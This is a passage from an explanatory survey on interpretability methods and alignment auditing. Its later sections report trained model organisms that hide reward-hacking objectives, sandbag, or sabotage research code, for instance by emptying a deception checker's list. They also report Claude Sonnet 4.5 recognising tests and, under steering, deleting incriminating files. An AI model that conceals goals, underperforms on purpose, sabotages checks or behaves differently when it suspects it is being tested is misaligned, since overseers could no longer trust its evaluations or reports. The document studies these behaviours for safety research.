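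The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut because it rises only a little when an active feature in an early layer also writes to later layers, but rises more when another feature activates in a later layer. The researchers found indirect signs of the same tendency in Gemma 2, an open model from Google. Graphs from a cross-layer transcoder attributed nearly all of the output to features in the first two layers, while graphs from separate transcoders for each layer spread it evenly across the layers.

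A commenter on the work argued that a missing step matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the small network on inputs other than "yes" and "no". The transcoder had trained on all 16 combinations of the usual inputs, so its perfect score is not evidence of how it would perform on others. A developer who wants to certify a model for untested inputs would need evidence from tests like the one the commenter suggested.

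### Google DeepMind's comparison with simpler probes

If sparse autoencoders find the concepts a model uses, they should help with practical tasks. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by using sparse autoencoder features to detect whether a user's prompt has a harmful purpose. They compared these features with linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the model's activations using weights learned from labelled examples.

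The team trained the probes on activations from a nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, using about 4,000 prompts, and tested them on 3,850 others from different collections. Some harmful test prompts included jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's refusals) that were absent from the training set. Some harmless ones contained alarming text but asked for something innocent, such as repeating the text in capitals. The team expected probes based on a few meaningful features to classify these unfamiliar prompts more accurately, because they would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data.

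Instead, the linear probe generalized better, scoring above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. The score is the chance that a random harmful prompt ranks above a random harmless one. Probes that used a single feature couldn't fit even the training data well. Probes that used about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

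The researchers also trained linear probes on the autoencoders' reconstructions instead of the original activations. Performance fell by only about 0.002 on familiar test prompts but by 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar ones. The reconstructions had therefore lost information about harmful intent, and a developer who tested only on familiar prompts would hardly have noticed.

The autoencoders did help the team find a flaw in their data. One of the features that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones responded to question marks, which worked because only the harmless set contained questions. The team corrected this before the comparison, and the correction probably helped the linear probes too. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could expose such flaws about as well. Their *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*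 adds that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to how useful an autoencoder is.

Smith and colleagues made improving sparse autoencoders a lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in it. They still recommend the method for exploring data and puzzling behaviour when nobody knows what to look for. They also acknowledge that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder might have done worse in this comparison.

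Autoencoders and transcoders are useful for finding behavior that researchers didn't anticipate. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the language model Haiku for a rhyming couplet, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the second line began, and suppressing "rabbit" made the model end the line with "habit". The researchers had expected the model to choose the rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. A linear probe could have confirmed that the model planned its rhyme in advance, but only if someone had already thought to look for this.

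Probes and feature dictionaries both have limits that make certification difficult. Probes are accurate but detect only dangers that someone has named and collected examples of. Feature dictionaries can reveal dangers nobody expected, with no assurance that they reveal all of them.

### What the unexplained remainder could contain

The size of the remainder is a poor measure of how dangerous it is. Suppose a model has a feature that triggers harmful behaviour and is active on one token in a million. If a dictionary omits the feature completely, the average reconstruction error rises by roughly one part in a million, which is negligible next to an error of 21.7%. Adding an entry for the feature would barely improve the training objective, so even a dictionary with an error of 0.1% could leave it out.

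Failing to find a problem is therefore weak evidence that there is none. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and that a search of its features would expose a dangerous model a quarter of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 7.7% (0.075/0.975). Lindsey and colleagues similarly write that in a safety case, a clean result from their present methods would justify only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous.

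A developer could ignore the part of a model's activations that the features fail to reconstruct if they proved a limit on its effects. Reconstruction error doesn't provide that limit because it is an average over ordinary text.

Even a complete dictionary of features would not show how the features act together. Thirty million features form about 450 trillion pairs. Ameisen and colleagues can calculate the direct weight between any two features, but many of the largest weights connect features that are never active together on ordinary text. To get readable results, they emphasize connections between features that are often active together. This is sensible for explaining normal behaviour, but it can hide a connection that matters only when an unusual prompt activates both features.

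Long chains of reasoning make the problem harder. Each graph explains one token, and Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained person usually needs one or two hours to understand a graph when the method works. At that rate, a chain of 5,000 tokens would take 5,000 to 10,000 hours. AI systems could do much of this reading, but they would still have to connect the graphs. The graph for the 4,000th token takes the previous 3,999 as fixed inputs, although the model wrote most of them. If an agent looks up a password in one step, opens a connection in another and sends a file in a third, each graph may show an ordinary action, and the reason for the sequence may lie in a choice the model made thousands of tokens earlier.

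## Reading neurons directly and training networks to be simpler

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are separate networks that researchers use to interpret a model, and whatever these networks get wrong stays unexplained. Two recent lines of work try to do without them. One studies the model's own neurons, on the view that researchers gave up on them too early. The other trains a new model with so few connections that people can trace its computations by hand.

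### Two famous examples, read again

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that most neurons are readable and that the field had misread the evidence against this. Cammarata, who works at the AI startup Goodfire, had helped produce that evidence at OpenAI. Its two classic examples come from InceptionV1, a 2014 image network.

The better-known one is a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which seemed unrelated. Researchers had studied it by generating images that activated it as strongly as possible. The training photographs contained so many cats and dogs that these images tended to include whiskers and fur, according to a Chinese trade-press account of the essay, 雷峰网's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*. Cammarata's team kept the generated images closer to the way real photographs activate the network, and also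 looked at what drives the neuron in the opposite direction. They concluded that it detects V shapes, including fox faces, flames and the jets from a fireboat. Round shapes such as balls and wheels have the opposite effect.

The other example is a circuit that Cammarata and Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons. They interpreted this as superposition, in which the network stores the car signal among the dog neurons for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons. The supposed dog neurons detect things that face the camera and have two matching sides, and pass this information to both the car circuit and the dog circuit. Cammarata knows of no second published circuit with the structure that the superposition explanation requires.

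InceptionV1's last layer had seemed almost completely unreadable. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to its design, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

Cammarata also tried to force superposition by cutting one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network. With so few neurons, the layer should then pack unrelated features together. Instead, 雷峰网 reports, each remaining neuron covered a broader family of related shapes, and one replaced ten curve detectors for different angles. This is evidence against superposition in that layer, but the test is fairly weak, because superposition works well only when the overlapping features rarely occur together, and most photographs contain many curves at once.

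### How a neuron branches

Cammarata's alternative explanation is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and learns to detect others during training, each related to the one before. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then the word "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think the neuron detected two unrelated things.

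Under superposition, a network groups features because they don't interfere with one another, so knowing one of a neuron's functions is almost no help in working out the rest. Under recursive generalization, each function is added for a reason that a researcher can follow by watching the neuron during training. That would make neurons much easier to explain afterwards. It helps less with prediction, because "iy" could have led to many equally reasonable additions, and nobody could have named this one in advance.

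### From 1.7% to 90%

A neuron in a modern language model usually multiplies two weighted sums, one of which acts as a gate that lets the other through, so its activation can be strongly negative or strongly positive. Cammarata calls these two directions poles and counts them separately. The figures below come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model.

| What the audits found | Share of neuron poles |
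|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |
| Two related jobs | about 7% |
| Not yet understood | about 2–4% |

In 2023, about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure used in a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI. One language model wrote a description of each neuron from text that activated it, and another tried to predict the neuron's activations from the description. The 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable, because the model, the tools and the standard all changed between them.

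The results depend heavily on the standard for deciding whether a neuron has one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds to the *Titanic* and, more weakly, to other voyages and to steam engines. Whether the auditor counts one job or three depends on how weak an activation must be to be ignored. An automated tool had also listed "unrelated jobs" for this neuron, but in many of those cases the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat", which the tool missed because it looked only at the preceding words. Cammarata treats the percentages as a rough guide. When the team examined smaller samples more closely and counted only strong activations, about 97% of the poles were not arbitrary mixtures.

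Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, judged neurons by what they add to a model's output. One neuron in a small Llama model adds the name "John" both when the prompt concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs cover two unrelated topics, but its effect on the output is the same. By the output standard, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. This result comes from a separate group and supports Cammarata's conclusion. The output standard makes neurons look simpler, but a developer can't use it alone to predict when a neuron will act, because that depends on the neuron's inputs.

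### What Goodfire's agents did

The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026), examined a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has a mixture-of-experts design. Each layer divides most of its neurons among small blocks called experts. A router picks a few experts for each token, and one shared expert processes every token.

The team decided what a neuron does by tracing which earlier neurons drove it in different contexts and which later neurons used its output. They grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than any other. The team accepts that some neurons really are polysemantic, and describes a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes.

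AI agents then experimented on neurons and wrote a short description of each, which the team tested in three ways. Using the description, a judge model was 95% accurate at telling text that activated the neuron from random text. In another test, a model predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token. Replacing the real activations with these predictions undid 73% of the reversible damage caused by removing the neuron. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token collection.

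Even at 95%, most of the judge's flags can be wrong if the neuron is rarely active. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in 100 of 100,000 passages and the judge is wrong 5% of the time in both directions. It will find 95 of the 100 passages but also flag 4,995 others, so only about 2% of its flags will be correct. The third test is more relevant to untested inputs, because the agents had to use the description to go beyond anything in the data.

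To see how many neurons someone would have to read for each token, the team kept only the 320 strongest of the 4,096 activations in each layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, rose by only 2.9%. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do, which removes one of the main reasons for preferring the features.

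Like reconstruction error, this is an average over ordinary text, so it doesn't limit the effect the discarded activations could have on unusual text. If each of the 3,776 weak activations in a layer shifted a later neuron's total by 0.01, the shifts would typically mostly cancel, leaving a combined shift of about 0.6. On an input where they all went in the same direction, the combined shift would be almost 38.

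### More neurons in larger models

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the pruning test on 23 open models. The test allowed each model the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons it had to keep for each token. Larger models needed a smaller share, which fell from 37.9% to 21.5% across the Gemma 3 family. But they have so many more neurons that the number they needed still rose.

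| Family | Sizes, in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 600 million to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

At 286,000 neurons per token, explaining a 5,000-token chain of reasoning would involve about 1.4 billion activations. Nobody would read these one by one, so the explanation would depend on AI agents to select and summarise them.

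The figure for Goodfire's own model also depends on which neurons are counted. The 7.8% figure excludes the shared expert, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. If it is included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them.

Mixture-of-experts models may also be an easy case. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee found that neurons in experts are consistently less polysemantic than those in ordinary models, and that the difference grows as the router uses a smaller share of the experts. This may be partly because the router sorts the tokens first. When inneratom-ai sorted the tokens in two such models with a standard grouping method instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. The same check has not yet been done on Goodfire's model, where routing depends much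 less on the token's identity. Cammarata reports that mixture-of-experts and ordinary models look roughly similar.

### Objections and replies

The essay attracted far more attention than interpretability research usually does. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that one researcher called it the most important AI paper of the year, while Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression.

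Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be reasonable, because they measure different things. Cammarata counts neurons with a recognisable job. ARC counts a network as understood when someone can calculate its performance from its weights, and knowing the jobs of five of the sixteen neurons in its 432-parameter network was not enough for ARC to do that. Cammarata told MIT Technology Review that some readers had taken the claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

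Another objection concerns the text researchers use to test their descriptions. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that interpretability is meant to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations. The post proposes testing Goodfire's methods on patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, gibberish, tokens known to make models malfunction, system prompts and jailbreaks. It also suggests that, at a minimum, an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. High accuracy against random text doesn't show that an explanation meets this standard, because reading the prompt might have worked just as well.

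Goodfire also has money at stake. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed buying or partnering with the company, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This is a reason to want outside replication, which is possible because the Qwen models are open. Outsiders have now tested the pruning result, but they had not tested the 90% figure by late November, when inneratom-ai promised a labelling study.

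Even if the figure is correct, it describes only the neurons, not attention or the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects features to overlap in the residual stream, where compression is needed much more, but not in the neurons, where overlap would cause too much interference. If that is right, the classic neurons were misinterpreted, but the superposition hypothesis is still partly true.

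Readable neurons already have some practical use. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that these neurons detect harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also found that using the neurons to steer a model's behaviour works about as well as using trained methods. The neurons require no additional training, so researchers can try them immediately on a behaviour for which nobody has collected examples.

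### Training with almost no connections

Cammarata's approach studies a network without changing how it is trained. Gao's team at OpenAI changed the training instead, a strategy that Barez and colleagues class as interpretability by design. The team used computer code to train weight-sparse transformers, small language models in which nearly all the weights are zero.

Training proceeds as usual, except that after each update the program keeps only the largest weights in each table and sets the others to zero. If a neuron's weights are 0.9, −0.05, 0.4 and 0.02 and the program keeps two, they become 0.9, 0, 0.4 and 0. The program keeps most weights at first, then gradually keeps fewer. In the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 remains, so a neuron with 2,000 possible inputs uses about two on average, and its computation can't be spread over many weak connections.

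The researchers then choose a narrow task and look for the circuit that performs it. In one task, the model must close quoted text in a Python program with the same mark that opened it, single or double. The researchers give every part of the model an on-off switch, train the switches to turn off as many parts as possible while keeping the error on the task below a set limit, and take the parts left on as the circuit.

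The circuit for quotation marks is short enough to describe in full. Near the start of the network, one neuron detects a quotation mark of either kind. Another activates positively for a double mark and negatively for a single mark. At the end of the quoted text, an attention component uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal from that position. The sign of the copied signal determines which mark the model writes.

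To check a circuit, the team fixes every part of the model outside it at its average activation and confirms that the circuit still does the task. They also remove only the circuit and confirm that the model then fails. They average over all the training text, because averaging over only the task's prompts could hide neurons the task depends on. For example, every prompt in this task ends inside quoted text, so a neuron active only inside quoted text would have a high average over the prompts. Fixing it at that average would preserve the information the task needs, making the neuron seem unnecessary. Its average over all the training text would be low, so the circuit would fail unless it included that neuron.

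The sparse models are usually compared with a circuit published in 2022 that explains how GPT-2 picks out "Mary" in sentences about Mary and John. That circuit contains more than two dozen attention components with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and it doesn't cover the blocks of ordinary neurons. The sparse models perform tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person can often understand the resulting circuit in a day. This comparison favors the new method, because the earlier team had to work with GPT-2 as it was. When Gao's team compared sparse and ordinary models with similar overall error on the same tasks, the sparse circuits were about 16 times smaller.

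The team used one circuit to predict a failure. In a task about nested lists, the model must close either one bracket or two. Its circuit estimates the depth of nesting by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text, so more text should dilute the signal. Two open brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100. The team predicted that the model would close too few brackets in long lists, and it did. Certification needs results like this, in which researchers use a mechanism to predict behavior on unfamiliar inputs and then confirm the prediction.

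### What sparsity costs

A weight-sparse model needs roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary model of the same capability. This is partly because AI chips are built to multiply full tables of numbers and gain little when most entries are zero. Gao's team also found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. Leading models have many thousands of times as many weights, so no developer could replace them with sparse models.

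Neurons and connections picked at random from a sparse model are generally much harder to interpret than those in the circuits the team isolated. The short descriptions therefore cover only selected tasks, and most of the model remains unexplained even at this size.

Bridges are an attempt to use sparse models to explain ordinary ones. Researchers train a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary model, with a pair of translators at each layer. One converts the ordinary model's activations into the sparse model's, and the other converts them back. The researchers train the translators so that a computation can begin in one model, switch to the other partway through and still give the right output. They can then change a single readable channel in the sparse model, such as the one for the type of quotation mark, translate the change and see whether the ordinary model responds as expected.

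A bridge brings back the problem that sparse training was meant to avoid, because it is another learned approximation and can be wrong on text unlike its training data. The team suggests building bridges for narrow kinds of text, where a sparse model might closely match a small part of a large one. Such a bridge could explain how a model handles one task, but it couldn't support a claim about everything the model does.

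### Stricter tests of understanding

Gao proposes two measures of how close researchers are to understanding a whole network. The first tests descriptions of features by using them alone to predict the activations, replacing the real values with the predictions, and measuring how much worse the model performs. The second tests circuits by causal scrubbing. A complete explanation would leave the model's performance unchanged in both tests.

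The zero scores Gao reported in 2025 came from the strictest versions of such tests. Goodfire's simulation test resembles the first measure, and recovering 73% of the damage is a real improvement over having no usable predictions. But the test covers only strong activations and replaces one neuron at a time, while the rest of the model runs normally and may correct the errors. Replacing every neuron at once would let the errors feed into one another. The checks on weight-sparse circuits are also weaker than full causal scrubbing. Fixing a part at its average shows that the task doesn't need that part, but not that the explanation of the remaining parts is right.

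Gao would like to build an interpretable version of GPT-1, a language model that OpenAI released in 2018, and use the lessons to try the same with GPT-2. Under this plan, researchers could learn which patterns to look for in the best models even if the method never scales to them.

### If every neuron had a label

The three-neuron network that fails on inputs above 2,000 is clean by Cammarata's standard. Each neuron has a short, exact label, such as "how far the input lies above 1,000" for the third, but the fault doesn't appear in any of the labels. To find the fault, someone has to combine the labels with the weights that connect the neurons to the output and work out the result for every possible input. In a large model, that calculation involves hundreds of thousands of active neurons per token and the attention between tokens.

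Labels drawn from examples could also miss the third neuron. Goodfire's agents can write text that activates a neuron more strongly than anything in the data does. This would help here, but the agents would need a reason to try it on a neuron that seemed to do nothing, and reading the neuron's weights would give them one.

A correct label for every neuron would still be very useful. For example, developers could search the labels for anything related to being watched and study how the model uses those neurons. They could also state a proposed explanation in words and test it far more quickly than they can now. But the labels would be comparable to the source code of a very large program, and programmers still miss bugs in code they can read line by line.

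Sparse connections would help with the remaining step, because they limit how many routes lead to an output. Suppose a developer wants to show that nothing can trigger a particular command, and traces its causes backwards through eight layers. There are 2⁸ = 256 routes if each neuron takes input from two others, and about 10²⁶ if each takes input from 2,000. Attention and the residual stream would add many more routes in a real sparse model, but a program might still be able to check them all. The proof would apply only to the sparse model, so the developer would have to deploy that model, at its full cost, to rely on it.

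## Audits of models with planted and real faults

Nobody can yet prove much about a commercial language model, so developers look for faults by auditing. An auditor questions the model, sometimes examines its activations, and reports behaviour that the developer did not intend. To measure how well auditing works, researchers run auditing games, in which one team trains a fault into a model and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is.

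### An objective hidden in 2025

Anthropic ran the best-known auditing game in 2025. Its researchers gave a model the secret aim of exploiting the mistakes of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how the model was made. A version of Claude 3.5 Haiku was trained on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, but others could do harm, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

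Human teams then audited the model, and three of the four found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). People can audit the same model this way only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic's researchers replaced the teams with an AI agent. It could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent succeeded 13% of the time, and often failed because it stuck to its first hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

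Interpretability tools and searching the training data were both key to winning, but how much each contributed is unclear. Agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, and failed with one trained on text that left out the fictional study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the autoencoder may have worked mainly as a complicated way of searching for the incriminating documents. When they let agents search the documents directly, the agents often typed "reward model" and found the study almost immediately. An outside assessor without the training data would not have this advantage.

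The same 2025 project tested an agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations at once. The agent found seven of ten planted behaviours, though a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced. A commenter noted that the agents missed two of the more dangerous behaviours: deliberately doing poor research work and writing code that fakes passing its tests.

### Fifty-six models with known faults

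To compare tools across many faults, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. They were all then trained not to confess to it.

An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, investigated each one 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

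| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | White-box? | Runs that found the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text for the model to continue, written in bulk by a helper model | No | 58.0% |
| Prompts that make the model write the user's next message, in bulk | No | 53.2% |
| Forced openings to the model's answers, in bulk | No | 51.6% |
| Nothing | No | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from an automated tester | No | 30.9% |
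| Steering the activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

White-box tools helped only with the easier targets. The tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. With the stronger training, the tools lowered the rate by three or four percentage points.

The tools sometimes found relevant evidence that the agent then failed to use. One model hard-coded the expected answers to programming problems, and a sparse autoencoder picked out a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Steering models towards honesty did harm because it made them report faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these. A more capable agent might do better with the same tools.

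The results provide little evidence about false alarms, because every model had a planted fault and a run counted as a success even if nine of its ten guesses were wrong. They can be used to roughly estimate how much an audit that finds nothing should reduce suspicion. If an assessor starts with a 10% suspicion that a model has a fault, finding nothing with the best tool would lower it to about 4.5%, assuming no false alarms. With a success rate of 22%, the average on the hardest group of models, it would fall only to about 8%.

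Even these figures may be too favourable, because training that targets one narrow behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's activity. A fault that emerges from ordinary training could be spread more widely.

### When some of the models are harmless

Two later games included harmless models, so the auditors could also make false accusations. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during tests. One team prepared five models. Two performed badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

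The auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and apply probes for deception. They identified one of the two sandbagging models, missed the other, and wrongly accused all three harmless models. The sandbagging models had learned to imitate a genuinely weaker model, so their wrong answers looked natural. A probe correctly pointed to one of them, but the distracting habits also set off the probes, and the auditors couldn't tell which readings to trust.

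In a second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours, in which they could train the models. They classified two of the five correctly, while random guessing would have averaged two and a half. Training on a single correct worked example from a test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model, so a developer could remove this fault without knowing whether it was there. Training was less useful for detecting the fault, because some harmless models improved as well. Taylor and colleagues also warn that training may restore abilities more easily in a password-locked model than in one that underperforms without having been deliberately made to.

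In the other game, the auditor classified all five models correctly. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations. In one, a saboteur had to repair a crashing program that checked for signs of deception, and its repair emptied the program's list of things to look for. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to judge the five models. The researcher put the probability of being a saboteur above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each harmless model.

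The agent's reports exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged individual transcripts correctly, but averaging the scores hid the evidence. If ten transcripts score 10 for misconduct and the other 2,090 average 2, the mean is only 2.04. The researcher caught the other two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

Treutlein and colleagues deliberately tested the easy case. They did not train the saboteurs to hide their actions or evade the audit. One saboteur did write that it might be in a test and that refusing a forbidden request might build trust, but the auditor could read this reasoning. The sample was also tiny. An auditor who missed 63% of saboteurs would still catch three out of three about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). By the same calculation, clearing two harmless models is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 78%.

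### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

Auditors of a real model have no list of its faults to check their findings against. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic gave it 100 invented scenarios in which an AI agent had an opportunity and a motive to do wrong, for example by deleting evidence against itself. The previous model, Sonnet 4, had misbehaved in about 11% of them. Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved, but more than 80% of the time it wrote that the situation looked like a test. It might have done better only because it was better at recognising tests.

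Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes an attempt to separate these explanations by steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations, or subtracting it, while the model runs. The researchers compared pairs of prompts to find four directions meant to represent the idea of being tested. One prompt stated that the assistant was undergoing testing in a simulated conversation, and its partner stated that the assistant was having a conversation with a user. Subtracting the second prompt's activations from the first's gave a direction. Ten more directions came from sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content".

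Suppose the activations are (3, 1) for the testing prompt and (1, 1) for its partner, so the direction is their difference, (2, 0). If the model's activations in some scenario are (4, 5), subtracting the direction gives (2, 5), which lowers only the number that differed between the two prompts. The researchers subtracted one direction at a time, at every token, and chose how much to subtract by trial and error. Too little had no effect, and too much made the model incoherent.

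| Scenarios | Mentioned a test, without steering | Misbehaved, without steering | Misbehaved, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested wrongdoing | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction |
| Sabotage of research | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Every direction in the first set made the model mention tests less often, and several made it misbehave. Steering with ten random features produced no misbehaviour, so disturbing the model doesn't alone explain the effect. This is good evidence that the perfect score came partly from recognising the tests.

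The 8% figure comes from the most effective of 14 directions, on scenarios designed to tempt the model, so it doesn't show that Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves 8% of the time when it suspects nothing. The figure could be too low if the steering left some recognition in place, or too high if it damaged the model's reasoning or weakened something related to ethics. In one case the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should, which is unusual when models misbehave without steering.

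Anthropic adds that the effect doesn't require a scheming model, since recognizing a test might just make the model's principles more salient. When measured without steering, the same features only weakly predicted which runs of an earlier version would go wrong. The experiment therefore found a defect in a test that counting good answers could not have revealed, but it did not show what the corrected score would be.

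In its June 2026 assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model mentioned significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested, and that its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use. The effects on behaviour had so far been modest.

### Turning activations into words

In the steering experiment, researchers had to guess which directions mattered. Several newer methods translate activations into words. The oldest, the logit lens, takes activations from partway through a model and applies the step that normally turns the final activations into next-word probabilities. This produces a list of words that the activations seem to represent. The logit lens works poorly in early layers, which may represent information differently from the last layer. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, is meant to correct for this by using a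 table of how small changes in earlier activations affect later ones.

*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* compared the two on small models from 2019. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers of one model and at 22 of 23 layers of another. It may still work well on the much larger models Anthropic built it for. A commenter in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* argues that the lens shows which concepts are present but not how the model computes with them.

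Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained a copy of a language model to answer questions about activations, which they inserted into the prompt as if they were words. This activation oracle could answer kinds of question that were not in its training, and it matched or beat the best earlier interpretability methods on tests of auditing. In the larger comparison by Sheshadri and colleagues, oracles were among the best white-box tools, improving on ordinary chat for 8 of the 14 behaviours.

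Training an oracle requires questions whose answers researchers already know, but training a natural language autoencoder does not. The autoencoder consists of two copies of the model. The first turns an activation h into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, giving ĥ. Training adjusts both copies to reduce |h − ĥ|², on the theory that a description good enough to rebuild the activation must contain much of its information. The autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

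That objective doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. The two copies could develop a private code, and in early experiments some began producing garbled text while their reconstructions improved. The researchers prevented this by first training both copies on ordinary summaries of text.

### How a translation can be wrong

Oracles and natural language autoencoders both produce false statements. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an oracle about a response concerning electronic locks, it gave a confident answer that users had chosen a phrase for being "sticky" in their minds, which had nothing to do with the conversation. Rewording a question could shift an oracle's scores by ten percentage points. Given a passage on Korean historical records, a natural language autoencoder named a particular chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Its errors are typically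 wrong details within the right theme.

An oracle's errors are harder to spot because the question suggests an answer. If someone asks whether a model believes it is being tested, "yes" is plausible whatever the activations contain. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reduces one source of bias by asking whether the model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", with the options in both orders, and averaging the results. Oracles can also omit information. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that stopped reporting particular concepts because of further training, even though the activations could still contain them.

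Researchers can check claims about the input by reading it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens are more often true. To test whether the descriptions relied on a private code, they paraphrased them or translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse.

Statements about what the model is thinking need a different check, in which researchers edit the description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. When Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, it planned, according to the description, to rhyme with "rabbit". The team changed "rabbit" and related words to fit "mouse" throughout the description, rebuilt the activation from each version, and steered the model by the difference. The couplet changed accordingly about half the time. This supports the description, but the success rate is well below what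 someone would need to rely on a single reading.

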